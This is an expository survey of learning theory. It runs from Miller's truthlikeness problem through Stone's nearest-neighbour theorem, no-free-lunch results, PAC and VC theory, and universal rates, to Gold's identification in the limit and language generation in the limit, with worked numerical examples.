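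Philosophers still disagree about whether a version of Miller's problem arises for probabilities. In *Accuracy, Language Dependence, and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* (2012), Branden Fitelson applies a variant of Miller's argument to degrees of belief, treated as estimates of a statement's truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). Pedersen and Glymour reply in *What Language Dependence Problem* (2012) that Fitelson's argument relies on nonlinear transformations of degrees of belief, and that a charitable reading of the theory he criticises would exclude them.

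Miller's numerical example reverses the ranking of two wrong guesses, but it does not affect convergence. The distance between any two points in p and q is at most about 4.24 times their distance in x and y, and vice versa, so guesses that converge to the truth in one description also converge in the other. For functions with infinitely many inputs, there may be no such bound. The average error of the guesses with the narrowing spike converges to zero, but their worst-case error does not, so the choice of loss can determine whether a learning rule converges.

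A user can often choose a loss by asking how much each kind of mistake matters, but a guess is then close to the target only for that user's purpose. Popper wanted to say that one theory is closer to the truth than another regardless of purpose. Some philosophers defend this idea by claiming that features such as "hot" and "rainy" mark real divisions in nature and "Minnesotan" does not. They then need evidence about which features are the real ones. In *Knowledge and Truth in Machine Learning*, Votsis asks a related question about deep learning in science, which is whether a highly accurate model is a mere stopgap or must capture some of the world's structure.

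Critics of truthlikeness pose a dilemma like Kim and Kang's argument. If inquirers can find out the truth, they do not need a measure of closeness to it, and if they cannot, they have no way to tell how close a theory is. But with a fixed measure, an inquirer can sometimes compare two guesses without knowing the whole truth. Suppose she learns only that it is rainy, and counts mistakes about heat, rain and wind. The guesses "cold, rainy and windy" and "cold, dry and windy" differ only about rain, so the first makes one mistake fewer, whatever the temperature and wind turn out to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that she can no longer tell which guess is closer if she does not know which features count. If the day is hot and windy, the second guess is closer by Miller's features.

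## Learning from random samples, and why no speed can be guaranteed

When closeness to the target is measured by error and the data are an i.i.d. sample, the k-nearest-neighbour rule gets as close to the target as any function can, whatever the distribution. The rule labels a new input by majority vote among the k examples closest to it. According to von Luxburg and Schölkopf, nobody knew whether any rule could do this until the statistician Charles Stone proved in 1977 that this one does. Stone's theorem applies when each input is a point in Euclidean space, meaning a list of d numbers for some fixed d. If k grows without bound as the sample size n grows, while k/n shrinks to zero, the rule's error tends to the Bayes error under every distribution. Setting k close to √n satisfies both conditions.

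### Why k must grow and k/n must shrink

The rule has to determine whether η(x), the probability of a positive label at x, is above or below one half. It estimates η(x) by the share of positive labels among the k neighbours. This estimate can be wrong because there are too few neighbours, so a few noisy labels decide the vote, or because the neighbours are so far away that the probability of a positive label there differs from η(x).

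Suppose that "positive" is the best label everywhere and that 10 percent of labels are wrong. With k = 1, the error stays at 18 percent for any sample size, as it did for the spam filter that copied the latest identical email. With k = 3, at least two of the three neighbours have wrong labels 2.8 percent of the time, and the error is 12.2 percent. With k = 5, the error is 10.7 percent. Every fixed k leaves the error above the Bayes error of 10 percent. By Hoeffding's inequality, the vote share differs from the average of η at the neighbours by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2kε²), which goes to zero as k grows.

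For the second condition, suppose instead that the labels are noise-free, all inputs between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the target is positive only between 0.4 and 0.6. If k = n/2, the neighbours of any input cover about half of the line, so at most about 40 percent of them are positive. With a large sample, the rule labels everything negative, and its error stays at 20 percent. If k = √n, a sample of 10,000 gives 100 neighbours, most of them within about 0.005 of the input, so only inputs that close to 0.4 or 0.6 have neighbours with both labels. In general, if a small region around x has probability q, about qn examples fall inside it, so the k nearest neighbours all lie inside it once k/n is below q.

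If η is continuous, these two facts are enough to prove the theorem. But Stone allowed η to jump anywhere. *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension* (Collins, Kumari and Pestov, 2020) explains how he dealt with this. For any small ε, η is continuous on some set containing all but a share ε of the inputs. The remaining inputs are rare, but they could still distort the votes if they were often neighbours of the others. Stone proved that a point can be among the k nearest neighbours of at most Ck other points in the sample, where C depends only on the dimension d. On a line, C is 2. If k other examples lie between two points, neither point is among the other's k nearest, so only the k closest examples on each side of a point can have it as a neighbour. The remaining inputs therefore make up, on average, at most a share Cε of the votes, and ε can be as small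 as one likes.

No such C exists in spaces of infinite dimension, and the theorem fails there. Collins and colleagues adapt a 1979 example by David Preiss to learning. The labels are noise-free and a fixed share of the inputs is positive, yet the nearest-neighbour rule ends up labelling almost everything negative. But for noise-free targets, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) note in *A Theory of Universal Learning* that some rule brings the error to zero under every distribution, given only mild conditions on the space of inputs.

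Neural networks can fail in the same two ways. In *Wide and deep neural networks achieve consistency for classification* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler study networks trained by gradient descent in the limit of infinite width and depth. Depending on the activation function, such a network copies the label of the nearest example, takes a majority vote of the whole sample, or takes a weighted vote in which nearer examples count for more. Copying the nearest label corresponds to k = 1 and the majority vote to k = n, and neither is consistent. They construct activation functions that give a consistent weighted vote, but these differ from the ones engineers commonly use.

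A consistent rule can also get worse before it gets better. Even the single-nearest-neighbour rule can get worse at the start. Suppose that 10 percent of inputs are exactly 0 and have a positive label, while the rest are equally likely to be anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000 and have a negative label. The rule's average error is 18 percent with one example and 19.1 percent with two. Theorists wondered for decades whether there could be a universally consistent rule that never gets worse on average. Pestov constructed one in 2022.

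### Every sample size is too small for some target

Stone's theorem does not give a sample size, and no theorem could give one large enough for every target. Suppose the spam filter records 20 yes-or-no features instead of four, so that there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible messages. By a no-free-lunch theorem in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook, for any learning rule that receives fewer than 524,288 examples, there is a noise-free target on which the rule's error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

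To prove it, suppose that all messages are equally common, and choose a target by tossing a coin for the label of each message. The sample contains fewer than half of the messages. On each message outside the sample, the rule is wrong with probability one half whatever it answers, because the sample carries no information about that coin toss. The rule's error, averaged over all targets and samples, is therefore above 1/4, so its average error is above 1/4 on at least one target. On that target, the chance of an error of 1/8 or more is at least 1/7, because otherwise the average error would be below 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4.

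The error can be even higher with smaller samples. With 1,000 examples, the same argument gives a target on which the average error is at least 49.9 percent, hardly better than guessing. A large sample doesn't solve the problem in general either. With 40 features instead of 20, the average error on some target is still above 49.99 percent after 100 million examples.

This does not conflict with Stone's theorem, because the bad target depends on the sample size. For any particular target with 20 features, 100 million examples will almost certainly include every message if all messages are equally common.

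### One target that is slow for ever

No learning rule can offer even the weaker guarantee that its error on each target eventually falls at some known pace, such as 1/n or 1/√n, after a sample size that depends on the target. Devroye (1982) proved this in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*. For any learning rule and any sequence of positive numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, … that falls to zero, however slowly, there is a single distribution under which the rule's error exceeds the Bayes error by more than aₙ for infinitely many sample sizes n. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) point out that this differs from worst-case bounds because the same distribution is bad at all these sample sizes.

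A later version of the theorem holds for every n, not just infinitely many, provided that the sequence never increases and starts no higher than 1/16. For example, the sequence could stay at 1/16 up to ten examples, then halve each time the sample size is squared. For some noise-free target, the rule's average error is then at least 3.1 percent with 100 examples, 1.6 percent with 10,000, 0.8 percent with 100 million and 0.4 percent with 10¹⁶.

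The proof again uses coin tosses to label the inputs, but now there are infinitely many possible inputs, numbered in decreasing order of probability. The probabilities decrease so slowly that all the inputs after the nth have a total probability of at least 8aₙ. A sample of n examples contains at most n different inputs, so the inputs it misses also have a total probability of at least 8aₙ. Since their labels are random, the rule will be wrong on about half of that probability, and its error is very unlikely to fall below 2aₙ. The probabilities of these unlikely events over all n sum to less than one half, which is small enough for some assignment of labels to keep the average error at or above aₙ at every sample size.

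Assuming that all inputs between 0 and 1 are equally likely and that η is perfectly smooth does not guarantee any speed, because a smooth function can still change arbitrarily abruptly. A guarantee requires a numerical limit on η, such as a maximum slope, and even then it may be weak. If each input is a list of ten numbers between 0 and 1 and only the maximum slope is known, halving the guaranteed gap above the Bayes error takes about 2¹² = 4,096 times as many examples.

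### How a small class gives a guarantee

With 20 features, there are 1,048,576 filters of the form "spam exactly when all of these features are present". If we assume that the target is one of them, we can calculate a sufficient sample size. Let the learner choose any filter in this class that fits all the examples. A filter whose error is above ε labels one random email correctly with a probability below 1 − ε, so it fits n independent emails with a probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The class H contains |H| filters, so the probability that any filter this bad fits the whole sample is at most |H|e^(−εn). This is at most δ when

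n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, the formula gives (13.863 + 2.996)/0.01, so 1,686 emails are enough for every target in the class and every distribution of mail. Without the restriction to this class, even half a million emails were too few for some targets. The size of the class matters little because only its logarithm appears in the formula, so a class a thousand times larger needs only 691 more emails. Reducing the permitted error tenfold requires ten times as many emails. If the target may lie outside the class, a similar calculation gives about 351,000 emails for a filter whose error is within one percentage point of the lowest in the class.

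If we allow every possible filter on 20 features, there are 2^1,048,576 filters, and the formula gives a sample size of about 73 million emails, far more than the number of possible messages. The guarantee therefore depends on restricting which filters are allowed.

### VC dimension

The formula is useless for a class with infinitely many functions, such as the threshold functions, each of which is positive for every number from some t upwards and negative below it. PAC theory, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis founded in the 1970s and Leslie Valiant developed in 1984, replaces ln|H| with the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them, some function in the class gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinite if it shatters sets of every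 size.

Threshold functions have VC dimension 1. They can give a single number either label, but given two numbers, they can never make the smaller one positive and the larger one negative. The "all of these features" filters have VC dimension 20. They shatter the 20 messages that lack exactly one feature each, because requiring a feature rejects only the message that lacks it. They cannot shatter 21 messages because that would take 2²¹ filters, and there are only 2²⁰. The VC dimension can differ from the number of adjustable quantities in a formula. Functions that are positive wherever sin(ax) is positive have one adjustable quantity, a, but their VC dimension is infinite.

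Bousquet and colleagues state the central result of PAC theory as a bound on error. If the target is in the class and the labels are noise-free, the best rule's average error under the worst distribution is, up to a constant factor, the VC dimension divided by n, or 1 if that is smaller. A class of infinite VC dimension therefore has no guarantee that covers all distributions. A class that shatters 2n inputs can label them in every possible way, so the no-free-lunch argument applies to those inputs. If the VC dimension is a finite number d, the class can label n inputs in at most (en/d)^d ways once n is at least d. For d = 20 and n = 10,000, that is about 10⁶³ of the 10³⁰¹⁰ possible ways, so a learner has far fewer candidates to rule out, even if the class is infinite.

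### Three speeds for a fixed distribution

A worst-case guarantee can be much too pessimistic about a particular problem. Antos and Lugosi point out that such bounds give the largest error at each sample size but do not describe how the error falls for one fixed distribution and target. Bousquet and colleagues cite experiments from the early 1990s in which the error fell much faster than PAC theory predicts. Engineers who collect more data usually keep drawing from the same source, so Bousquet and colleagues study a different guarantee. A class is universally learnable at rate R if some rule's average error is at most C·R(cn) for every sample size n, where the positive constants C and c may depend on the distribution.

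"A Theory of Universal Learning" proves that, for noise-free targets, every class with at least three functions, apart from some degenerate cases, has one of exactly three optimal rates.

| Optimal rate | Example | What an adversary can do |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, e^(−n) | Thresholds on the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, … | Cannot contradict every prediction for ever |
| Linear, 1/n | Thresholds on the real numbers | Can contradict single predictions for ever, but not ever-larger groups of them |
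| Arbitrarily slow | All functions on the real numbers | Can contradict ever-larger groups of predictions for ever |

The last column describes a game. An adversary names an input, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary calls the prediction wrong. The adversary may continue only while some function in the class fits all the answers so far. With thresholds on the real numbers, the adversary can always name a number halfway between the largest negative input and the smallest positive one, so the game can go on forever. With thresholds on the whole numbers, the learner can keep predicting "negative". Once the adversary contradicts this at some input x, the threshold must be one of the numbers from 1 to x, and the adversary soon runs out of them. A second version of the game, which is harder for the adversary, separates the linear rate from the arbitrarily slow one. The adversary names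 one input, then two at once, then three, and the learner predicts all the labels in each group. To continue, the adversary has to call every label in the group wrong, and some function in the class must still fit all the answers. With thresholds on the real numbers, the adversary loses when it has to name two numbers, because the learner can predict "negative" for the smaller and "positive" for the larger, and no threshold makes both predictions wrong.

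Suppose the target is positive from 1,000 upwards, and the numbers 999 and 1,000 each make up 1 percent of the inputs. Once both have appeared in the sample, only one threshold fits, so the guess is exactly right. The probability that either is missing after n examples is at most 2 × 0.99ⁿ, which is below 1 in 10,000 when n is 1,000. On the real numbers, there is always a gap between the largest negative example and the smallest positive one. If all numbers between 0 and 1 are equally likely, a threshold in the middle of this gap has an average error of about 1/(2n), or 0.05 percent with 1,000 examples. *Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning* (2023), which allows more than two labels, proves that if the adversary can play the simpler game for ever, every rule has some distribution under which its average error is at least 1/(33n) for infinitely many n.

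A class of functions can have a fast universal rate but no worst-case guarantee. Suppose the inputs are divided into numbered blocks, with k inputs in block k, and the class contains every function whose positive inputs all lie in one block. This class shatters every block, so its VC dimension is infinite and it has no worst-case guarantee. But a learner can label everything negative until it sees a positive example. That example identifies the block and leaves finitely many candidates, so the error falls exponentially under every distribution.

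A learner cannot use an exponential rate to work out how many examples to collect, because the rate depends on a constant c that the learner does not know. If the numbers 999 and 1,000 each made up one input in a billion, the sample would have to contain billions of examples before both were likely to appear, so c would be tiny.

Hanneke and Mingyue Xu extended this approach to noisy labels in *Universal Rates of ERM for Agnostic Learning* (2025). They studied rules that choose a function with the fewest mistakes on the sample, and asked how quickly its error approaches the lowest error in the class. The gap again shrinks in one of three ways: exponentially, faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slowly.

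### When the sample is not i.i.d.

Weather records and streams of email are not i.i.d. samples, but they may still have stable long-run frequencies. In a stationary ergodic process, the probabilities do not change over time, and the long-run frequency of every event equals its probability. *Strongly-Consistent Nonparametric Forecasting and Regression for Stationary Ergodic Sequences* (2007) gives a rule for predicting numerical labels, and the rule converges under every such process if the target's slope is bounded. Some such condition is necessary, because Andrew Nobel proved in 1999 that no rule converges under every stationary ergodic process when both the inputs and the labels may depend on the past.

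Hanneke's *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* drops the assumption of stable frequencies but keeps a fixed target and noise-free labels. His condition for learning covers every sequence of sets A₁, A₂, A₃, … in which each set lies inside the one before and no input belongs to all of them. The long-run share of inputs that fall in Aₖ must, on average, go to zero as k grows. An i.i.d. process meets this condition because the share is the probability of Aₖ, which goes to zero. The sequence of inputs 1, 2, 3, … does not. If Aₖ contains all numbers from k upwards, every Aₖ has a long-run share of 100 percent, and nothing in the sample bears on the labels of later inputs.

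Hanneke proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for some rule to learn every target from a finite labelled sample, meaning that the rule's long-run average loss goes to zero as the sample grows. A single rule can do this under every process that meets the condition if it is also allowed to adjust its guess as new unlabelled inputs arrive, but not otherwise.

Learning is easier if the correct label arrives after every prediction. Suppose one message arrives once, a second message twice in a row, a third four times, a fourth eight times, and so on. If a filter is trained on only a finite part of this stream, almost none of the later mail will match the messages it was trained on. A filter that keeps learning needs to make only one mistake per new message, or about 20 in the first million emails. For this setting, Hanneke identified a weaker condition that every learnable process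 must meet. For every way of dividing the possible inputs into countably many non-overlapping sets, the number of sets that the inputs have fallen into must grow more slowly than the number of inputs.

Moïse Blanchard proved in 2022 that this condition is also sufficient when the loss is bounded. He constructed a single rule that succeeds under every process meeting the condition, and showed that the ordinary nearest-neighbour rule does not. His rule copies the label of the nearest earlier example, but limits how many later predictions can rely on the same example. Stone's geometric lemma gives a comparable limit in Euclidean space when the data are i.i.d., so the rule does not have to impose one there.

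### Are all learning algorithms equally good?

In the 1990s, the computer scientist David Wolpert drew a much stronger conclusion from no-free-lunch theorems, that "all learning algorithms are equivalent" on average. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates his result with someone who predicts each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction algorithms. Each algorithm makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. An algorithm that expects tomorrow to be like today therefore does no better on average than one that expects the opposite.

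In Wolpert's theorems about classification, only mistakes on inputs outside the sample count, and every algorithm has an average error of one half. By this measure, cross-validation, which tests guesses on examples held back from learning and picks the best, is no more justified than picking the guess that does worst. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz reports that some readers see these theorems as a radical form of David Hume's scepticism about induction.

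The average depends on treating all histories, or all targets, as equally likely. Critics reply that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If each of the 65,536 filters in the four-feature problem is equally likely to be the target, the labels of fifteen messages carry no information about the label of the sixteenth. Wolpert answered that anyone who prefers a different weighting has to justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald respond that equal weights need a justification too, and that Wolpert has not given one. They also see no reason to think that any objective probability distribution over learning problems exists.

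They accept a weaker conclusion that does not need equal weights. For any algorithm whose only input is data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. This follows from the theorem about 524,288 examples if doing well means having low error at a fixed sample size. But if it means only that the error must eventually reach the Bayes error on i.i.d. data in Euclidean space, the conclusion is false, because Stone's rule does well in every situation.

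Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main reply to the sceptic is that most standard algorithms take a model as input, as well as data. For the rule that minimises mistakes on the sample, the model is a hypothesis class. For a Bayesian learner, it comes from the prior, and without a prior the algorithm has no output. We can then ask whether an algorithm does well relative to whatever model it is given. The calculation that gave 1,686 emails is a justification of this kind. For any finite class that contains the target, it supports choosing a filter that fits the sample over choosing the one that makes the most mistakes.

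This reply does not justify the choice of model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that although every inductive inference needs some assumption, Hume was wrong to conclude that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. A spam researcher has to defend only a claim about spam. However, if the evidence for that claim is inductive, it needs a further assumption, and so on without end. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not claim to have stopped this regress.

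A filter can be tested without assuming that the target was in the class from which the learner chose it. If any filter has an error of 1 percent or more, the chance that it labels all 299 fresh emails in a test correctly is below 5 percent. A researcher who assumed the wrong class can therefore find out whether the chosen filter is good anyway. But the calculation still requires the fresh emails to be an i.i.d. sample from the mail that the filter will receive in future, which spammers have an incentive to prevent.

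## Finding the exact answer, and the easier task of producing correct examples

The learning rules in the last section only had to reduce their error, so they could stay wrong about rare inputs forever. In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold asked when a learner can find the exact answer. His model, identification in the limit, has no probability distribution. The target is a set, or equivalently a function that is 1 on members and 0 on everything else. Gold called the set a language, partly because he wanted to understand how people learn a language from the sentences they hear.

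The learner is given a class of possible sets, one of which is the target. It sees members of the target one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every member eventually appears. After each example, the learner guesses which set is the target, without being told whether earlier guesses were right. It identifies the target if, whatever the order of the examples, it eventually settles on the correct set and never changes its guess again. It identifies the class if it can do this for every set in the class.

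### All numbers, or all but one

One class contains the set of all whole numbers 1, 2, 3, … and, for each number j, the set of all these numbers except j. No learner identifies this class.

Suppose some learner could always settle on the target when it is either the set of all positive whole numbers or that set with one number missing. An adversary withholds 1 and shows 2, 3, 4 and so on. If this continued forever, the target would be "all but 1", so the learner must eventually guess that. Say it does so after seeing 9. The adversary then shows 1, withholds 10, and shows 11, 12, 13 and so on until the learner guesses "all but 10". Next, the adversary shows 10, withholds the next number that has not yet appeared, and repeats the process. Every withheld number appears later, so the target is the set of all numbers. But the learner keeps returning to guesses of the form "all but j", so it never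 settles on the right answer. The argument assumes nothing about how the learner works, so more computing power would not help.

Ordinary induction succeeded in the raven problem because any non-black raven would eventually appear. In this problem the exception is a number missing from the target, and such a number looks the same as one that is in the target but has not appeared yet.

A learner that always guesses "all numbers except the smallest not yet seen" identifies every set of the form "all numbers except j", because every number below j eventually appears. It fails only when the target is the set of all numbers, because the smallest unseen number then keeps rising.

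### Angluin's tell-tales

In 1980 Dana Angluin found the general condition. A tell-tale for a set L, in the form that Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation*, give, is a finite set T of members of L such that no set L′ in the class satisfies

T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L.

In other words, once the learner has seen T, no other set in the class that lies inside L fits the data. If the class is countable, meaning its sets can be put in a numbered list, some learner can identify it if and only if every set in it has a tell-tale. A learner that has to be a computer program also needs a procedure for listing the tell-tales.

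In our example, the empty set is a tell-tale for "all but j", because no other set in the class lies inside "all but j". The set of all numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite set T leaves out some number j, and the smaller set "all but j" then also contains T. For example, if T is the numbers from 1 to 1,000, "all but 1,001" contains T.

Tell-tales are enough because a learner can go down the list and guess the first set that contains the whole sample and whose tell-tale has already appeared. If an earlier set lacks a member of the target, the learner rules it out when that member appears. An earlier set that contains the target and more never qualifies, because its tell-tale includes something outside the target. The learner therefore eventually guesses the target and never changes its guess again.

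Every finite class meets Angluin's condition, but few rich infinite classes do. Gold had already proved that no learner can identify a class containing every finite set and at least one infinite set. The regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a machine with a finite number of internal states can recognise, form such a class. Random examples do not help, because Angluin's condition also determines which countable classes a learner can identify from i.i.d. samples, as Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit*.

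### What labels add

Now suppose the learner sees every number, labeled as a member or a non-member. It can guess "all numbers" until a non-member j appears, then switch to "all but j". This is ordinary induction again, and it identifies the class with at most one change of guess. Even a learner that always guesses "all numbers" is wrong about at most one number, which will matter later for whether an unlearnable target can be approximated.

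Gold's theorem is therefore about what a learner can find out from members alone. With labels, a learner can predict each label before seeing it, and we can count its mistakes. In *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (2024), Zhou Lu asks when the total number of mistakes has a finite bound that may depend on the target but not on which inputs arrive or in what order. Theorists already knew that such a bound exists for every target in a countable class. Lu proves that a class has this property exactly when it is a countable union of online-learnable classes.

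A class is online-learnable if one number d bounds the mistakes for every target in the class. The smallest such d is called the Littlestone dimension. It is also the number of rounds for which an adversary can keep contradicting the learner in the game from the last section. The labelled "all but one" class has d = 1, even if we replace the whole numbers with the real numbers, which makes the class uncountable.

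Threshold functions show what "countable union" adds. An adversary can force d mistakes on a set of 2ᵈ thresholds by always asking about an input that divides the remaining thresholds in half, so an infinite set of thresholds is never online-learnable. Thresholds on the whole numbers still meet Lu's condition because they form a countable union of classes with one function each. Thresholds on the real numbers do not meet it, because each online-learnable class in the union could contain only finitely many of them, and countably many finite sets cannot cover the real numbers.

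Lu's learner runs a separate learner for each part of the union and follows the one with the lowest score. The nth learner's score is n plus the number of mistakes it would have made so far. Suppose the target is in part k, whose learner makes at most d mistakes. That learner's score never exceeds k + d, so Lu's learner only ever follows one of the first k + d learners, and it abandons any whose score rises above k + d. It therefore makes at most (k + d)² mistakes, which is 49 if the target is in the third part and d is 4. For the converse, suppose some learner has a finite mistake bound for each target. For each whole number m, the targets with a bound of m form an online-learnable class, and together these classes make up the whole class.

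The condition stays the same if the inputs are i.i.d. and the bound must hold under every distribution. Making only finitely many mistakes is therefore different from having an error rate that approaches zero. For thresholds between 0 and 1, the midpoint rule had an average error of about 1/(2n) after n examples. These errors add up to about seven expected mistakes in the first million predictions, and the total grows without bound as predictions continue.

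### Naming a new member

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) keeps Gold's set-up, in which the learner sees only members of the target and gets no feedback, but changes the task. The learner, called a generator, no longer has to identify the target. After each example, it guesses one new member. It generates in the limit if, after finitely many mistakes, every guess is a member of the target that has not yet appeared. Every set in the class must be infinite, because otherwise the generator could run out of new members.

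For the "all but one" class, the generator can output one more than the largest number it has seen. If the target is "all but 5", this is wrong only while the largest number seen is 4. Any five different members of the target include one above 5, so the generator makes no more mistakes after five different examples.

The examples never show that the generator has reached this point, because any new number it outputs might be the missing one. No fixed number of examples is therefore enough for every target in the class. *GenLimitLib* (Li and Zhang, 2026), a library of computer-checked proofs covering 30 papers in this field, sets out three guarantees that differ in the order of their quantifiers. In uniform generation, one number of examples is enough for the whole class. In non-uniform generation, the number may depend on the target, and in generation in the limit, it may also depend on the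 order of the examples. The "all but one" class allows non-uniform generation but not uniform generation.

### An algorithm for every list

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every countable class of infinite sets has a generator that succeeds, including those that fail Angluin's condition. Their algorithm works through a numbered list L₁, L₂, L₃, … that contains the target.

The obvious method is to find the first set on the list that contains the whole sample and name its lowest unseen member. This fails if a larger set containing the target comes earlier on the list. Suppose "all numbers" is first and the target is "all but 5". No example rules out "all numbers", so once 1 to 4 have appeared, the generator names 5 forever, even though 5 is not in the target.

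When two sets both fit the sample and one lies inside the other, it is safer to draw from the smaller one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore call a set critical if it fits the sample and lies inside every earlier set on the list that also fits. At step t, their algorithm finds the last critical set among the first t and names its lowest unseen member. Suppose the list runs "all numbers", "all but 1", "all but 2" and so on, the target is "all but 3", and the examples arrive in increasing order. At step 3, the algorithm draws from "all numbers" and wrongly names 3. From step 4 on, it draws from "all but 3", so every number it names is correct.

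| Step | Examples so far | Last critical set | Number named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | All numbers | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | All numbers | 3 (wrong) |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4 | All numbers | 3 (wrong) |
| 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | All but 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | All but 3 | 7 |

The general proof has three steps. First, the target eventually becomes critical and stays critical, because only finitely many sets come before it, and each one that does not contain the whole target is ruled out when a member it lacks appears. Second, critical sets are nested, because each lies inside all the earlier ones. Third, once the target is critical and the algorithm's search has reached it, the last critical set is either the target or a subset of it, so anything the algorithm names from then on is a member of the target.

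The adversary who defeated every learner in Gold's game cannot make this algorithm produce a wrong example. By withholding 1, then 10, and so on without end, the adversary can make the algorithm draw from "all but 1", then from "all but 10", and never from the full set. But all these sets lie inside the target, the set of all numbers, so the algorithm produces only correct examples even if it never identifies the target.

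This version has to determine whether one set on the list lies inside another, which no program can decide in general. A second version only has to check whether a particular string belongs to a particular set. It compares the sets on the first m strings and raises m until it finds a new string in the last set that still looks critical. Raising m can only move the algorithm to an earlier set on the list, and this can happen at most t − 1 times during step t, so the search always ends.

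The list is essential. No generator succeeds for the class of all infinite sets of whole numbers, because an adversary can keep showing new numbers that the generator has not yet named. These numbers form an infinite set, and the generator never names a member that has not already been shown.

*Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for generation for classes of any size, with a computer-checked proof. We assign each possible target a finite set of its members as a witness, and call the target active when the sample contains its witness and nothing outside the target. Generation is possible exactly when we can choose the witnesses so that, for every finite sample, all the active targets have infinitely many members in common. In our example, the number j + 1 can be the witness for "all but j". A finite sample then activates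 only finitely many of these sets, and they share all but finitely many numbers. Witnesses only have to ensure that the active targets share members not yet in the sample, whereas a tell-tale has to rule out every smaller set.

Generation is harder than PAC learning in at least one respect. If two classes are each PAC learnable, so is their union. But in *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation*, Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues (2025) construct two classes that each have a successful generator but whose union has none, even though one of the two is countable. So there is no general way to merge generators for two classes into one that works for their union.

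### How much of the target a generator covers

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm guards against incorrect examples by drawing from smaller and smaller sets. A set containing only the sample and multiples of 1,000 may fit the data as well as the set of all numbers, and it is safer to draw from. In some cases, the share of the target that the algorithm ever produces falls to zero. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs. They compare the early mistakes, when the algorithm draws from sets that are too large, to hallucination.

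Requiring a generator to cover the whole target can bring back Gold's problem of identifying it. If the generator eventually listed all the unseen members of the target at once, adding the sample to that list would identify the target. Researchers have therefore studied requirements between complete coverage and merely producing correct examples. One measure of coverage uses the share of the target's first N members, in some fixed order, that the generator names before they appear in the sample. The measure is the lowest level to which this share keeps returning as N grows. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) reports that the first guarantee was one eighth. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) raised it to one half for every countable class.

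No generator can guarantee more than one half. The adversary shows one string for each string the generator names, so it can show about half of the early strings before the generator names them, even if the generator knows the target. If the generator names nine strings per example, the corresponding limit is 90 percent. The limit of one half therefore comes from the rules of the game and does not imply a ceiling on the variety of a real model's output.

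A generator can produce a high share of the target's strings overall and still leave gaps that grow without bound. For example, it could skip k numbers in a row starting at 10ᵏ, for every k, and still cover almost all numbers. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore measure the lowest share covered in any sufficiently long stretch. The best guarantee by this measure can be any value from zero to one half, and for some classes it is zero for some target. One generator can achieve the best possible value for every target at once when the strings lie along a line. But if the strings are points in two or more dimensions, as when a language model represents text by lists of numbers, a generator that does best for one target may have to do worse for another.

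### Forgetting, missing data and sample size

The results so far assume that the generator remembers every example. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) studies generators that respond only to the current example and output an infinite set instead of a single string. These generators still succeed for every countable class, as long as no example repeats infinitely often. In the "all but one" class, the generator can respond to x with "every number above x". If the target is "all but 5", this answer is wrong only when x is below 5, which happens finitely often.

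Limited memory reduces coverage much more. With 11 possible sets, a generator with no memory can guarantee only that it will infinitely often name a set covering 1/252 of the target. Remembering any fixed number of the most recent examples does not improve this guarantee, because the adversary can put long runs of uninformative examples between the useful ones. Keeping five well-chosen examples raises the guarantee to 1/10. A trained language model does not closely match any of these generators, because its weights carry a summary of all its training text.

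Kleinberg and Wei (2025) show that generation is still possible when the adversary shows only an infinite part of the target and never reveals the rest. For every countable class, some generator succeeds, and if the part shown has a lower density of α in the target, the generator can cover at least α/2. They use the "all but one" sets to show what changes when data are missing. Suppose the target omits one odd number and the adversary shows only even numbers. No generator can then reliably name a set on the list that lies inside the target, because the data don't indicate which odd number is missing. But the rule "one more than the largest number seen" still works, since the largest number seen eventually passes the missing one.

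Privacy widens the gap between the two tasks further. Differential privacy requires that changing any one example barely changes the probabilities of the outputs. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that private generation is possible for every countable class. They also prove that when an adversary orders the examples, no private learner can identify the target even in a class of two sets, "all numbers" and "all numbers except 1", which can be told apart only by whether 1 appears.

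None of these results limits the number of examples a generator may need. For a finite class, Kleinberg and Mullainathan show how to find a number that is enough. Consider every group of sets in the class that has only finitely many strings in common, and let m be the largest number of strings that any such group shares. After m + 1 different examples, the sets that contain all of them must share infinitely many strings, and the generator can safely draw on those. But m can be enormous. If two sets share exactly a billion strings, an adversary can show those billion first, and the generator still can't tell which of the two sets is the target.

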